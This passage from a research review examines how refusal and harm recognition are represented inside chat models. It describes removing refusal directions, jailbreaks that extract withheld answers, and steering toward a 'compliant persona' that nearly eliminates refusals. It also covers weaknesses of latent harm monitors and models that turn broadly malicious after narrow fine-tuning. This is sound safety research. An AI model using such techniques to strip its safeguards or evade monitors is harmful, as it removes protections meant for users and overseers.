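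In OLMo-3, only 0.10 of the refusal direction's length lies in the moral subspace. Refusal also depends on a narrow channel. To measure how many directions the hidden states vary in at a given token, Reblitz-Richardson used the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the hidden states varied equally in two directions and not at all in any others, the ratio would be 2. At the marker just before OLMo-3's reply it was 14.7, compared with more than 40 at tokens in the text itself. Three other chat models had ratios between 8.6 and 12.8 at this point.

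This narrowness makes a low overlap weaker evidence, however. At OLMo-3's marker, genuine moral directions scored lower than random ones. Since the measurement can't detect moral content there, a low score doesn't show that the refusal decision lacks it. The next step was therefore to remove the refusal direction and see what the model could still do.

### Removing refusal from OLMo-3 and from Llama-3.1-8B

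Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights at one layer so that the layer could no longer write along the refusal direction, then measured refusals and accuracy on 48 moral questions. OLMo-3's results were very different from the Llama-3.1-8B results given earlier, which come from the same test.

| Model and requests | Refusal rate, before → after | Moral judgment accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
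| OLMo-3-7B, borderline and harmful | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| OLMo-3-7B, harmful | 0.575 → 0.00 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 0.90 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

OLMo-3 stopped refusing entirely in both tests. On 48 moral judgment questions, it gave one more wrong answer than before in the first test and two more right answers in the second. A probe for moral content still scored 100%.

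In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit removed only about half of the refusals, and the model gave about seven fewer correct answers. Removing a direction for the assistant's tone of voice didn't reduce the number of correct answers, and removing random directions had almost no effect, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, the model gave about four fewer correct answers but still refused 90% of the harmful requests. In this model, moral judgment declined before refusal did, the opposite of what one would expect if refusal were a separate behavior added on top of moral judgment.

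GPT-OSS-20B is a different kind of exception because no single direction removed its refusals while keeping its replies coherent. The best candidate changed only 4% of the refusals.

The OLMo-3 result also depends on how one removes the direction. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights unchanged and subtracted the refusal direction from the output of layer 16 as the model ran. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in fluent text. Moral judgment again barely changed. The direction clearly affects refusal, but this result doesn't fit the idea that more of it always means more refusal.

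None of these tests used harmful fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout a model. They show that OLMo-3 can stop refusing and still keep its moral judgment, but they don't show that fine-tuning produces this result in the same way.

### What information refusal depends on

A patching experiment on OLMo-3 asked which information in a request affects the decision to refuse. It used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. The steps were as follows:

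1. Run the model on both requests and copy the relevant hidden-state information from one run into the other.
2. Measure how far this moves the model along the refusal direction. This is the full effect.
3. Repeat the copy, but transfer only the part of the difference that lies along the $k$ strongest moral directions.
4. Divide the second effect by the first.

If the full copy moves the model by 10 units and the restricted copy moves it by 2.4, the fraction is 0.24. Reblitz-Richardson measured the same fraction for a moral-judgment direction, which separates the model's states before approving verdicts from its states before disapproving ones.

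| Moral directions copied | Fraction of effect on refusal | Fraction of effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three. Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, somewhat more than all 16 moral directions together. Random directions had almost no effect.

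Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgment draws on much more of what the model represents. This would explain why removing refusal changes so little else. But the harmfulness direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and the experiment doesn't identify what accounts for the rest. The experiment also measured movement along internal directions, so it doesn't show how often the model's replies would change.

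The evidence is also limited in other ways. The refusal results come from 42 request pairs, 23 in the original run and 19 in a replication. For the 16 moral directions, the 95% interval for refusal is 0.13 to 0.41, but the study gives no interval for the gap between 0.24 and 0.66. In a related comparison using the three-direction moral subspace, judgment exceeded refusal by 0.21, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The study estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether the difference is real.

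The result may also be specific to OLMo-3, the only model given the full causal test. In a smaller patching test at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. If refusal in Llama depends on broad moral content, its refusal direction probably carries some of that content, which would explain why removing that direction damages moral judgment. At layer 12 of OLMo-3, the fractions were 0.43 and 0.53, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. The Qwen2.5-7B test had 19 pairs, too few to draw a conclusion.

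### Changes beyond refusal

Safety training may also do more than add a refusal direction. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that disabling about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a chat model's weights greatly reduced its ability to produce harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, but left most other abilities intact. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, so recognising harm and producing harmful answers depend partly on different weights.

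In base models, the same kind of intervention damaged general ability more for each reduction in harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tracked this difference across the OLMo-3 checkpoints and found that it emerged gradually, especially after preference optimisation. Immediately after supervised fine-tuning, most of the difference disappeared when they also disabled refusal. The later training stages therefore seem to reorganise how the model produces harmful answers, even though the largest change in its behaviour comes earlier.

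This complicates the idea that safety training is a thin addition, since refusal may be easy to remove while other effects of that training remain in the weights. Orgad and colleagues say they can't fully distinguish the effects of safety training from those of extra training in general. However, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, did not show the separation once they disabled refusal.

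### Answers that models refuse to give

A model that still refuses can also retain the information it withholds. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three small chat models for numbers such as the average IQ of a country's population or the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. The models refused 63% of the time on average. Many of the quantities are ill-defined, and the researchers did not check whether the models' answers were true.

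Shrivastava and Holtzman used jailbreaks to obtain numbers that the models otherwise refused to give. They then gave each model the harmless prompt "This document describes", followed by the name of a country or occupation, and trained a linear probe on the final hidden state to predict the number. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between predicted and actual answers on held-out cases exceeded 0.8 in all three models. Results were weaker for political leaders and invented people.

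Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked on the chat models too, particularly for countries, so some of this information survived the training that taught the models to refuse. A probe might also succeed indirectly. For example, if a model's answers about IQ follow its information about national wealth, a probe that detects wealth could predict those answers.

To see whether the same information affected other answers, the team asked the models to compare pairs of countries, occupations or leaders, again using a jailbreak to get answers. They built a ranking from up to 15,000 comparisons per question. In Gemma-2-9B, the rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women had correlations above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. This is consistent with the model using the information, but the team did not test this by altering the hidden states. The study also covers only numerical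 attributes, so it doesn't establish that detailed instructions for causing harm also remain decodable.

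## Whether a harmfulness probe measures recognition

Most of the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests comes from probes, and a probe uses whatever best separates its two sets of training prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic, vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. Fine-tuning doesn't change the prompts, and a model still has to process the word "bomb" to explain how to build one. A probe that relied on differences in topic or wording would therefore keep working in any model that could still read its input, even one that no longer recognised harm.

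Harmful and harmless datasets can differ greatly in wording. Lee and colleagues separated AdvBench from Alpaca, a common pairing in this research, with an AUC of 0.992 using only the words of the prompts and no language model. Their classifier applied logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which count the words in each prompt and give rarer words more weight. A probe that scores 0.99 on these two datasets may therefore have detected only the choice of words.

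### Testing probes on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) examined this problem in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts from seven public datasets and harmless ones from four, and trained probes on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

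They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset and tested them on datasets not used in training. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe labelled harmful for two models, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
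| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The threshold could explain part of this failure, since accuracy can fall sharply even when the probe still ranks the prompts mostly correctly. But in the last row the probe flagged ordinary Dolly prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones, so the ranking must be wrong at least among the highest scores. Phrasing is a likely cause, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could do well by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless.

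Wang and colleagues tried naive Bayes, a simple method that compares how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts. On test prompts from the same datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on such prompts therefore can't show that the probes used anything beyond wording, though this result doesn't prove that they relied on wording.

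In a third experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts of each harmful prompt and kept the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these cleaned prompts harmful, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless, so the original phrasing had evidently caused many of the false alarms.

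These results show what the probes learned, but the hidden states may contain more information. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca can tell the two datasets apart by their overall phrasing, so it doesn't have to detect the one word that makes a request dangerous. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the original prompts still scored higher than their cleaned versions.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. Three of the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when asked directly whether prompts were safe. This is better evidence of recognition than a probe's accuracy, because the models had no labelled examples from which to learn each dataset's quirks. But the team asked about the original prompts, not the cleaned ones, so the models could also have relied on alarming words.

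### High scores in an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, measured harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. They used harmful prompts from BeaverTails, divided into seven categories such as violence and privacy violation, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. At each checkpoint they computed the difference of means at layer 15 and scored held-out prompts along it. The AUC, which they had expected to rise as the model learned, was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation, when the weights are still essentially random.

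A simplified model shows how this can happen. At initialisation, each word has a random vector, and random vectors with thousands of numbers are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose that a prompt's hidden state is just the sum of its words' vectors, $x(t)=\sum_v n_v(t)\,e_v$, where $n_v(t)$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs in prompt $t$ and $e_v$ is that word's vector, with length 1. Scoring a new prompt along the difference of means $r$ then gives

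$$r\cdot x(t)\approx\sum_v\left(\bar n_v^{\text{harmful}}-\bar n_v^{\text{harmless}}\right)n_v(t),$$

where $\bar n_v$ is the average count of the word in each training set. If "steal" occurs 0.1 times per harmful prompt and never in harmless ones, each "steal" in a new prompt adds 0.1 to its score. The direction has become a word-count classifier, even though the model has learned nothing.

A probe's score is therefore a poor test of whether a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm. A probe reaches 0.9 on these prompts even with an untrained model, so it could still reach 0.9 if fine-tuning had destroyed everything the model had learned about harm. The right baseline is then 0.9, not the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a complete loss of recognition would lower the score only from nearly 1.0 to 0.9.

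The comparison looks worse when measured by the distance between the two groups. Under the normal-distribution formula used earlier for rotated probes, an AUC of 0.90 puts the averages 1.8 standard deviations apart, and 0.97 puts them 2.7 apart. If an untrained model scored 0.90 on the same prompts, word choice alone could account for about two thirds of the separation behind a trained model's score of 0.97. Tian and colleagues found AUCs above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, but on different prompts and without an untrained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that separation required learning.

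Maruyama and Pace next had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. On these prompts, the AUC early in training was lower, at about 0.6 to 0.8. It then rose during training, with some abrupt jumps, and was high in the finished chat model. They also tested harmful prompts against Wang and colleagues' cleaned versions, which use the same phrasing. The AUC was about 0.5 to 0.7 near initialisation and increased fairly steadily with training.

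So the model learns something that separates harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. The usual test doesn't show this learning because the score is near its maximum from the start. When the harmless prompts were also rephrased, early scores were high again, presumably because the two groups again differed in phrasing.

### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

A probe can also score well by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested for both problems in 15 open chat models. They built 38 "readers", each a way of computing a harm score from hidden states. The readers included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and several refusal directions, applied at the end of the instruction or the end of the prompt.

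The main test set contains 2,248 requests, reworded so that the harmful ones look harmless and the harmless ones look harmful. The 1,712 harmful requests include misspelled requests, requests wrapped in a persuasive argument and jailbreaks. Some of the 536 harmless requests have the same jailbreak wrapping, and others contain violent words. For example, one user wants synonyms of "happy" that they can "murder" in an essay.

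A monitor can always catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so the team compared each reader with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. If a model refused 24 of the 536 harmless prompts, the team set the reader's threshold so that it also flagged 24. They then compared the harmful prompts the reader flagged with those the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

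To find out whether a reader detects harm or the coming refusal, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, behave differently. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which A's score separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, using only prompts on which the two models disagree. Let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their measure of coupling to the decision is

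$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

Suppose both models give every prompt the same score, as they would if the score depended only on the text. If the prompts that A refused score higher 70% of the time, the ones that B refused score higher only 30% of the time, because those are the prompts that A answered. The coupling is then $0.7+0.3-1=0$. If the models' scores differ, and the prompts that each model refused score higher 70% of the time on that model's own scores, the coupling is $0.7+0.7-1=0.4$. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal word, which measures the decision directly, has a coupling of 0.49.

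| Source of the score | Coupling | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.05 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.09 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Refusal direction, end of prompt | 0.44 | 44.5% |
| Probability of a refusal opening | 0.49 | 31.4% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0 | 23.9% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 0 | 34.9% |
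| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 39.5% |

The figures are medians. The linear probe and the two text classifiers were trained on 2,000 examples of each class, and Latent Guard on 100. A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate, smaller model computes to summarise a text. Every reader that caught clearly more harmful prompts than the model refused had a coupling of at least 0.25. Readers with a coupling of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 percentage points.

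A score that follows the refusal decision can outperform the refusals themselves because it is graded and picks up cases where the model nearly refused, or refused in words that the search for refusal phrases missed. A language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help. A linear probe at the end of the prompt became a worse monitor when trained on more harm labels. It beat the refusals by 8.2 points with 100 examples per class but fell 2.5 points below them with 2,000, while its coupling dropped from 0.25 to 0.12.

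The study supports one part of the claim that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Scores at the end of the instruction depend little on whether the particular model will refuse, while Latent Guard and the refusal directions at the end of the prompt correlate closely with its decision. Zhao and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the two positions by a different method.

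The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the separate harm signal reflects a judgment beyond the prompt's wording. At the end of the instruction, the original Latent Guard ranked the reworded prompts less accurately than word counts did in every model, with a median AUC of 0.62 against 0.75. Linear probes reached 0.81, but classifiers on sentence embeddings reached 0.79 to 0.81. If a harm signal at this position survives fine-tuning, much of it could be information that a much simpler text classifier would also find.

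Linear probes clearly outperformed the text classifiers in one case, harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. With 2,000 examples per class, the probe had a median AUC 0.11 higher than the matching classifier on sentence embeddings, and it did better in all 15 models. The hidden states therefore contain information about harm that the sentence embeddings lack, though a probe needs many labeled examples to find it.

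The coupling measure also has a weakness. If model A refuses a request because it registers the request as more dangerous than model B does, even a perfect measure of recognition would follow each model's refusals. Mishra and colleagues think this matters little for the reworded prompts, where the content is plainly harmful or harmless and the models differ mainly in whether the rewording gets them to comply. But that is the point in dispute, since a persuasive argument might work by making the request register as less harmful.

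None of these models had undergone harmful fine-tuning. Comparing a monitor with a model's refusals is meaningless when the model refuses nothing, because any working monitor would catch more harmful requests.

### Steering, matched pairs and accepted requests

Defenders of the recognition claim can cite steering experiments. In the reply-inversion task, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about whether a request was dangerous. This could not happen if the direction only recorded phrasing and no later part of the model used it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, removing a harm direction from one of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Refusals fell substantially on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse.

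Steering can also reveal differences between directions that AUC misses. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six stages of OLMo's training and added them to the finished chat model. The earliest produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals, although their AUC was already about 0.9. Directions from 100,000 steps onward had modest effects of the expected kind, and those from after pretraining had strong effects. The early directions may have failed partly because later training changed the model's representations in general, so this is a somewhat unfair test of those directions.

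Steering shows that the model uses a direction, but not that the direction represents harm. Chat models have refused safe questions about killing a computer process, which suggests that they may refuse partly because of alarming words. If so, steering along a direction that represents alarming words would also change whether the model refuses. Reply inversion makes it less likely that the direction represents alarming words instead of harm, because the model has to answer a question about harm, but alarming words could influence that answer too.

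Pairs of nearly identical requests, such as those that Leong and colleagues used to trace refusals through Llama 2, address the problem more directly. A probe could still be detecting the replaced word rather than the harmfulness of the request, because "bomb" is a more alarming word than "pie" in any sentence.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made this harder by matching topics as well. In one kind of contrast, the harmless request asks for an analysis of a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while the harmful one asks for help adapting it for unauthorised use. Language models generated the candidates, and Schwarz checked each by hand and kept 450 pairs. The main set of 70 pairs gave these AUCs:

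| Classifier | Ordinary test prompts | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, after training on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | about 0.955 |

The first two columns come from classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. On the matched pairs, word counts did little better than guessing, while the probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But at the old thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests, so they responded strongly to dangerous topics.

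After training on matched pairs, the probes scored close to perfect, so the hidden states contained the distinction that the original probes had mostly missed. Schwarz tested three models, two of them in versions that their publishers had edited to weaken refusal, and the probes could still separate matched harmful and harmless requests in those two. However, a classifier using only word counts also reached about 0.955 after the same kind of training, perhaps because the language models that wrote the pairs favoured certain verbs for harmful requests. Only a small part of the probes' score therefore needs an explanation beyond word choice.

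Zhao and colleagues found that accepted harmful requests still group with other harmful requests in the model's activations at the end of the instruction. This doesn't rule out that the probe measures vocabulary, because an accepted request for a weapon contains the same kinds of words as a refused one. The refused harmless requests are more informative. Models often refuse these because they sound dangerous, so a measure of vocabulary should group them with the harmful requests, but they grouped with the harmless ones.

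Mishra and colleagues also question which requests count as accepted. Zhao and colleagues identified them in a run without the markers that follow the instruction, where refusals are rarer. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, refusals fell mostly because the models gave incoherent replies. For Llama-3-8B, removing the markers enlarged the accepted harmful group from 39 requests to 226, but the share it actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. The comparison between models, which kept the markers in place, also supports the finding about the two positions.

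Studies that remove the refusal direction have a similar limit. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the AUC for detecting harmful requests changed by no more than 0.003 after the removal. This shows that the detector didn't depend on the refusal direction, but a detector that responded only to vocabulary would be just as stable. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) also found that harmful and harmless requests remained separable, but warns that AdvBench's prompts are worded very similarly and that the result still needs testing on other datasets.

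### Controls, and which studies used them

Five controls would make it much harder to mistake wording for recognition:

- **An untrained model.** Running the same probe on a model with random weights shows how high the score can be when there is nothing to recognise.
- **A word-count baseline.** A text classifier trained on the same prompts shows how much of the score wording can explain.
- **Matched pairs.** Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar phrasing remove the easiest cues.
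- **New datasets.** Testing on prompts from other sources reveals whether the probe has learned the habits of one collection.
- **Control labels.** Training the same probe on labels unrelated to harm shows what the method produces when the concept is absent.

The last control goes back to Hewitt and Liang, who in 2019 proposed "control tasks", in which a probe can only memorise arbitrary labels. If the probe does almost as well on these tasks as on the real one, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to fit data.

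Maruyama and Pace tried a version of this by shuffling the harm labels of their training prompts 20 times. The AUC averaged 0.512, as it should, but individual runs at late checkpoints were often far above or below 0.5. The difference of means explains why. If a share $p$ of the first shuffled group is really harmful, and a share $q$ of the second, the difference between the groups' averages is, apart from noise,

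$$(p-q)\,(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

With $p=0.51$ and $q=0.49$, the vector is 2% as long as the true difference but points the same way. AUC doesn't depend on length, so the score can be almost perfect. If $p$ is the smaller share, the vector points the opposite way and the AUC is close to 0. A single run with shuffled labels can therefore be badly misleading.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used control labels differently, to test whether rotation was specific to harmfulness. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The harmfulness direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos then built 38 other directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How"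 or is longer than average. In the reasoning models, these rotated by similar amounts. Tian and colleagues measured a larger rotation after harmful fine-tuning, but without such controls it is hard to tell how much of it was specific to harmfulness.

Tsatsos also used several of the other controls. He trained the probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words, and tested them on kinds of prompt left out of training. The AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. It changed by at most 0.027 in the later versions, whose further training was not aimed at removing refusals. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes therefore detected something beyond wording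 that remained after further training, though how much depended on the test set.

The three studies that probed models after harmful fine-tuning met fewer of the controls:

| Control | Leong and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | No | No | Partly: base models without safety training |
| Word-count baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Matched pairs | Only in the original model, for tracing refusals | No | Partly: both classes from one dataset |
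| New datasets | Yes | No | Partly: new prompts, in one model |
| Control labels | No | No | No |

Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new datasets, while Leong and colleagues' probes still worked on new datasets, at least in the middle layers. Tian and colleagues drew all their prompts from a single cybersecurity collection, which limits differences in topic but not in phrasing. Zhang and colleagues' plot of hidden states after benign fine-tuning is weaker evidence. Latent Guard also kept working after harmful fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues provided a word-count baseline for it, but only on models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

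Lee and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of persistence. They took harmful and harmless prompts from the same dataset, where word counts reached an AUC of only 0.834 to 0.846. After harmful fine-tuning, the fixed probe scored above 0.846 in 67 of 72 tests. On new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.824 to 0.942, which is 0.011 to 0.129 higher than word counts. Probes trained on three base models without safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the original prompts, only 0.026 to 0.043 below their chat versions, so Lee and colleagues attribute the surviving separation to pretraining.

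A stricter test would apply Schwarz's matched pairs to a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, training probes on some pairs and scoring them on others. A score that stayed near 0.98 would be hard to attribute to topic. Word counts alone give 0.955, so the margin above that would measure what the model retains beyond vocabulary.

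## Whether the retained signal can still change behaviour

Even if a fine-tuned model still contains a signal that a request is harmful, a probe can't show whether that signal affects the model's replies. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the replies change.

The most direct test for refusal would be to add the original model's harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states after harmful fine-tuning, then count refusals. If refusals returned, that would suggest the signal still promotes refusal but is being overridden, whereas no return at any workable strength would suggest the signal is no longer linked to refusal. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test by copying in the original model's hidden states, but those contain far more than the harm signal. Other teams have intervened on related signals in models that had stopped refusing or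 behaving well.

### Character directions in corrupted models

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Unlike a model that has stopped refusing, which helps users who ask for something harmful, an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice to a user who asked an innocent question.

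*Intrinsic Guardrails*, a 2026 ICML paper by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, examines what happens to a model's representation of character when such training corrupts it. It uses persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". A persona vector is usually the difference between a model's average hidden states when it displays a trait and when it doesn't. Anthropic found that these vectors are active before the reply begins, so they predict the character a model is about to adopt.

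Researchers mapped personality traits to directions inside the models, using standard psychological profiles such as the Big Five and some traits specific to language models. These directions were arranged very similarly in aligned models and their corrupted fine-tunes. Removing the directions that separate well-meaning from hostile characters, including the "evil" vector, raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, while amplifying them lowered it below 3%. Vectors computed from the original chat model also controlled misalignment in the corrupted fine-tunes without adjustment.

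Removing a direction for "evil" makes a model worse, possibly because the direction works as a scale from kindness to malice, which the model uses to stay away from the malicious end. Suppose that friendly replies score −3 on this scale and malicious ones +3. Removing the direction sets both scores to 0, which moves friendly replies towards malice. Doubling the scores moves friendly replies to −6, further from malice.

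The experiment is a causal counterpart to a fixed probe. A direction that the team found before the damage still influenced the model afterwards, so the later layers must still have been responding to it. The result applies to harmfulness only by analogy, because the "evil" vector represents the character of whoever is replying, while the harmfulness direction represents what the user has asked for. The corrupted models had also learned to behave badly in general, which is different from learning to answer harmful requests. The result therefore makes it more plausible, but does not show, that the harmfulness direction also keeps its influence through fine-tuning.

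A direction's ability to steer a model back to good behaviour is also weak evidence of what the direction represents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search through 1,000 features, which are directions in the hidden states that a separate network had learned to identify. The feature that did most to realign misaligned models responds to explanatory, consumer-oriented writing. Among the rest of the top ten, one responds to sad news and another to text in a question-and-answer format. None of these three represents harm. They may work by making the model write like a helpful reference source.

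*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the view that the relevant structure predates the fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted persona directions for four unrelated domains from Qwen2.5-14B before any misaligned training. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random directions, and 82% of their shared core lay outside the directions for writing style.

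In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that the model's ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them consistent does deteriorate. They test this through behaviour, by having models answer a moral questionnaire in different roles and measuring how much the answers vary between roles and within each one. Both views can be right, since the average directions for "evil" and "kind" could stay in place while the model gets worse at staying in a role.

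### How an adopted character affects refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, connect character to refusal more directly, though they used models with their original weights. They computed a "compliant persona" direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from two sets of system prompts. For example, one prompt in the first set tells the model to be an unrestricted expert who answers every question in full, while one in the second tells it to refuse to share any substantive information. They added the direction at layer 20 and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

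The table shows the results for Llama. Every row after the first includes the compliant persona.

| Further intervention | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 97.4% |
| None | 1.6% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
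| Add it at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add it at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate in the late layers, deciding whether the model expresses a refusal that it has already computed. Their strongest evidence is the recovery to 96.8%. But this follows almost automatically from the design, because they removed the direction at the layer where they had just added it. With $v$ for the persona direction, $\hat v$ for the same direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ for the steering strength,

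$$(h+\alpha v)-\big((h+\alpha v)\cdot\hat v\big)\hat v=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v.$$

The added term disappears for any value of $\alpha$. The failure at layer 18 is also predictable, because a removal there comes before the addition and can't undo it. The result at layer 20 counts against part of the conclusion. The right-hand side is the hidden state of an unsteered model without its persona component, and this model refused almost as often as the intact one, so Llama's ordinary refusals hardly depend on that component at layer 20.

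The results at later layers are more informative. At layer 22, two layers after the addition, most of the persona's effect could still be removed along the same direction. At layer 24, only about half could, presumably because the layers in between had passed the effect on to other parts of the hidden state.

Adding the refusal direction late brought back many refusals, which suggests that a stronger signal can partly offset the persona's effect of raising $b$ in the formula. The failure at layer 14 is harder to interpret because the replies rarely contained refusal phrases and a safety classifier labelled 98.1% of them unsafe, yet a second judge found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a different kind of failure.

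"Persona" is also a generous name for the direction, because the prompts behind it contrast complying with refusing, which makes an effect on refusal unsurprising. Its cosine with the refusal direction at layer 20 is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply that direction reversed. But the study doesn't show that a character unrelated to compliance, such as a cheerful or a pompous one, would have the same effect. Steering Llama also produced more replies that were neither harmful nor refusals (56.2%) than harmful ones (42.2%), although the model still answered 50 harmless questions coherently.

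A push towards compliance in the late layers can stop refusals in a model whose weights have never changed. A similar override could realistically explain why the identity-shifted Llama 2, which had learned to present itself as an obedient assistant, complied with harmful requests while still separating them from harmless ones. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that prompts matching a character learned in fine-tuning can make a model substantially easier to jailbreak. Measuring and then removing the compliant direction in the identity-shifted model would test the explanation.

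### Training against a harmfulness probe

A retained harm signal could also be used for retraining. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, another ICML 2026 paper, tried this on models whose refusal mechanism was missing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) covers the same approach in more detail. Its two models are Llama-3-8B, after an automated tool had removed its refusal direction, and an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which never had a moderation mechanism.

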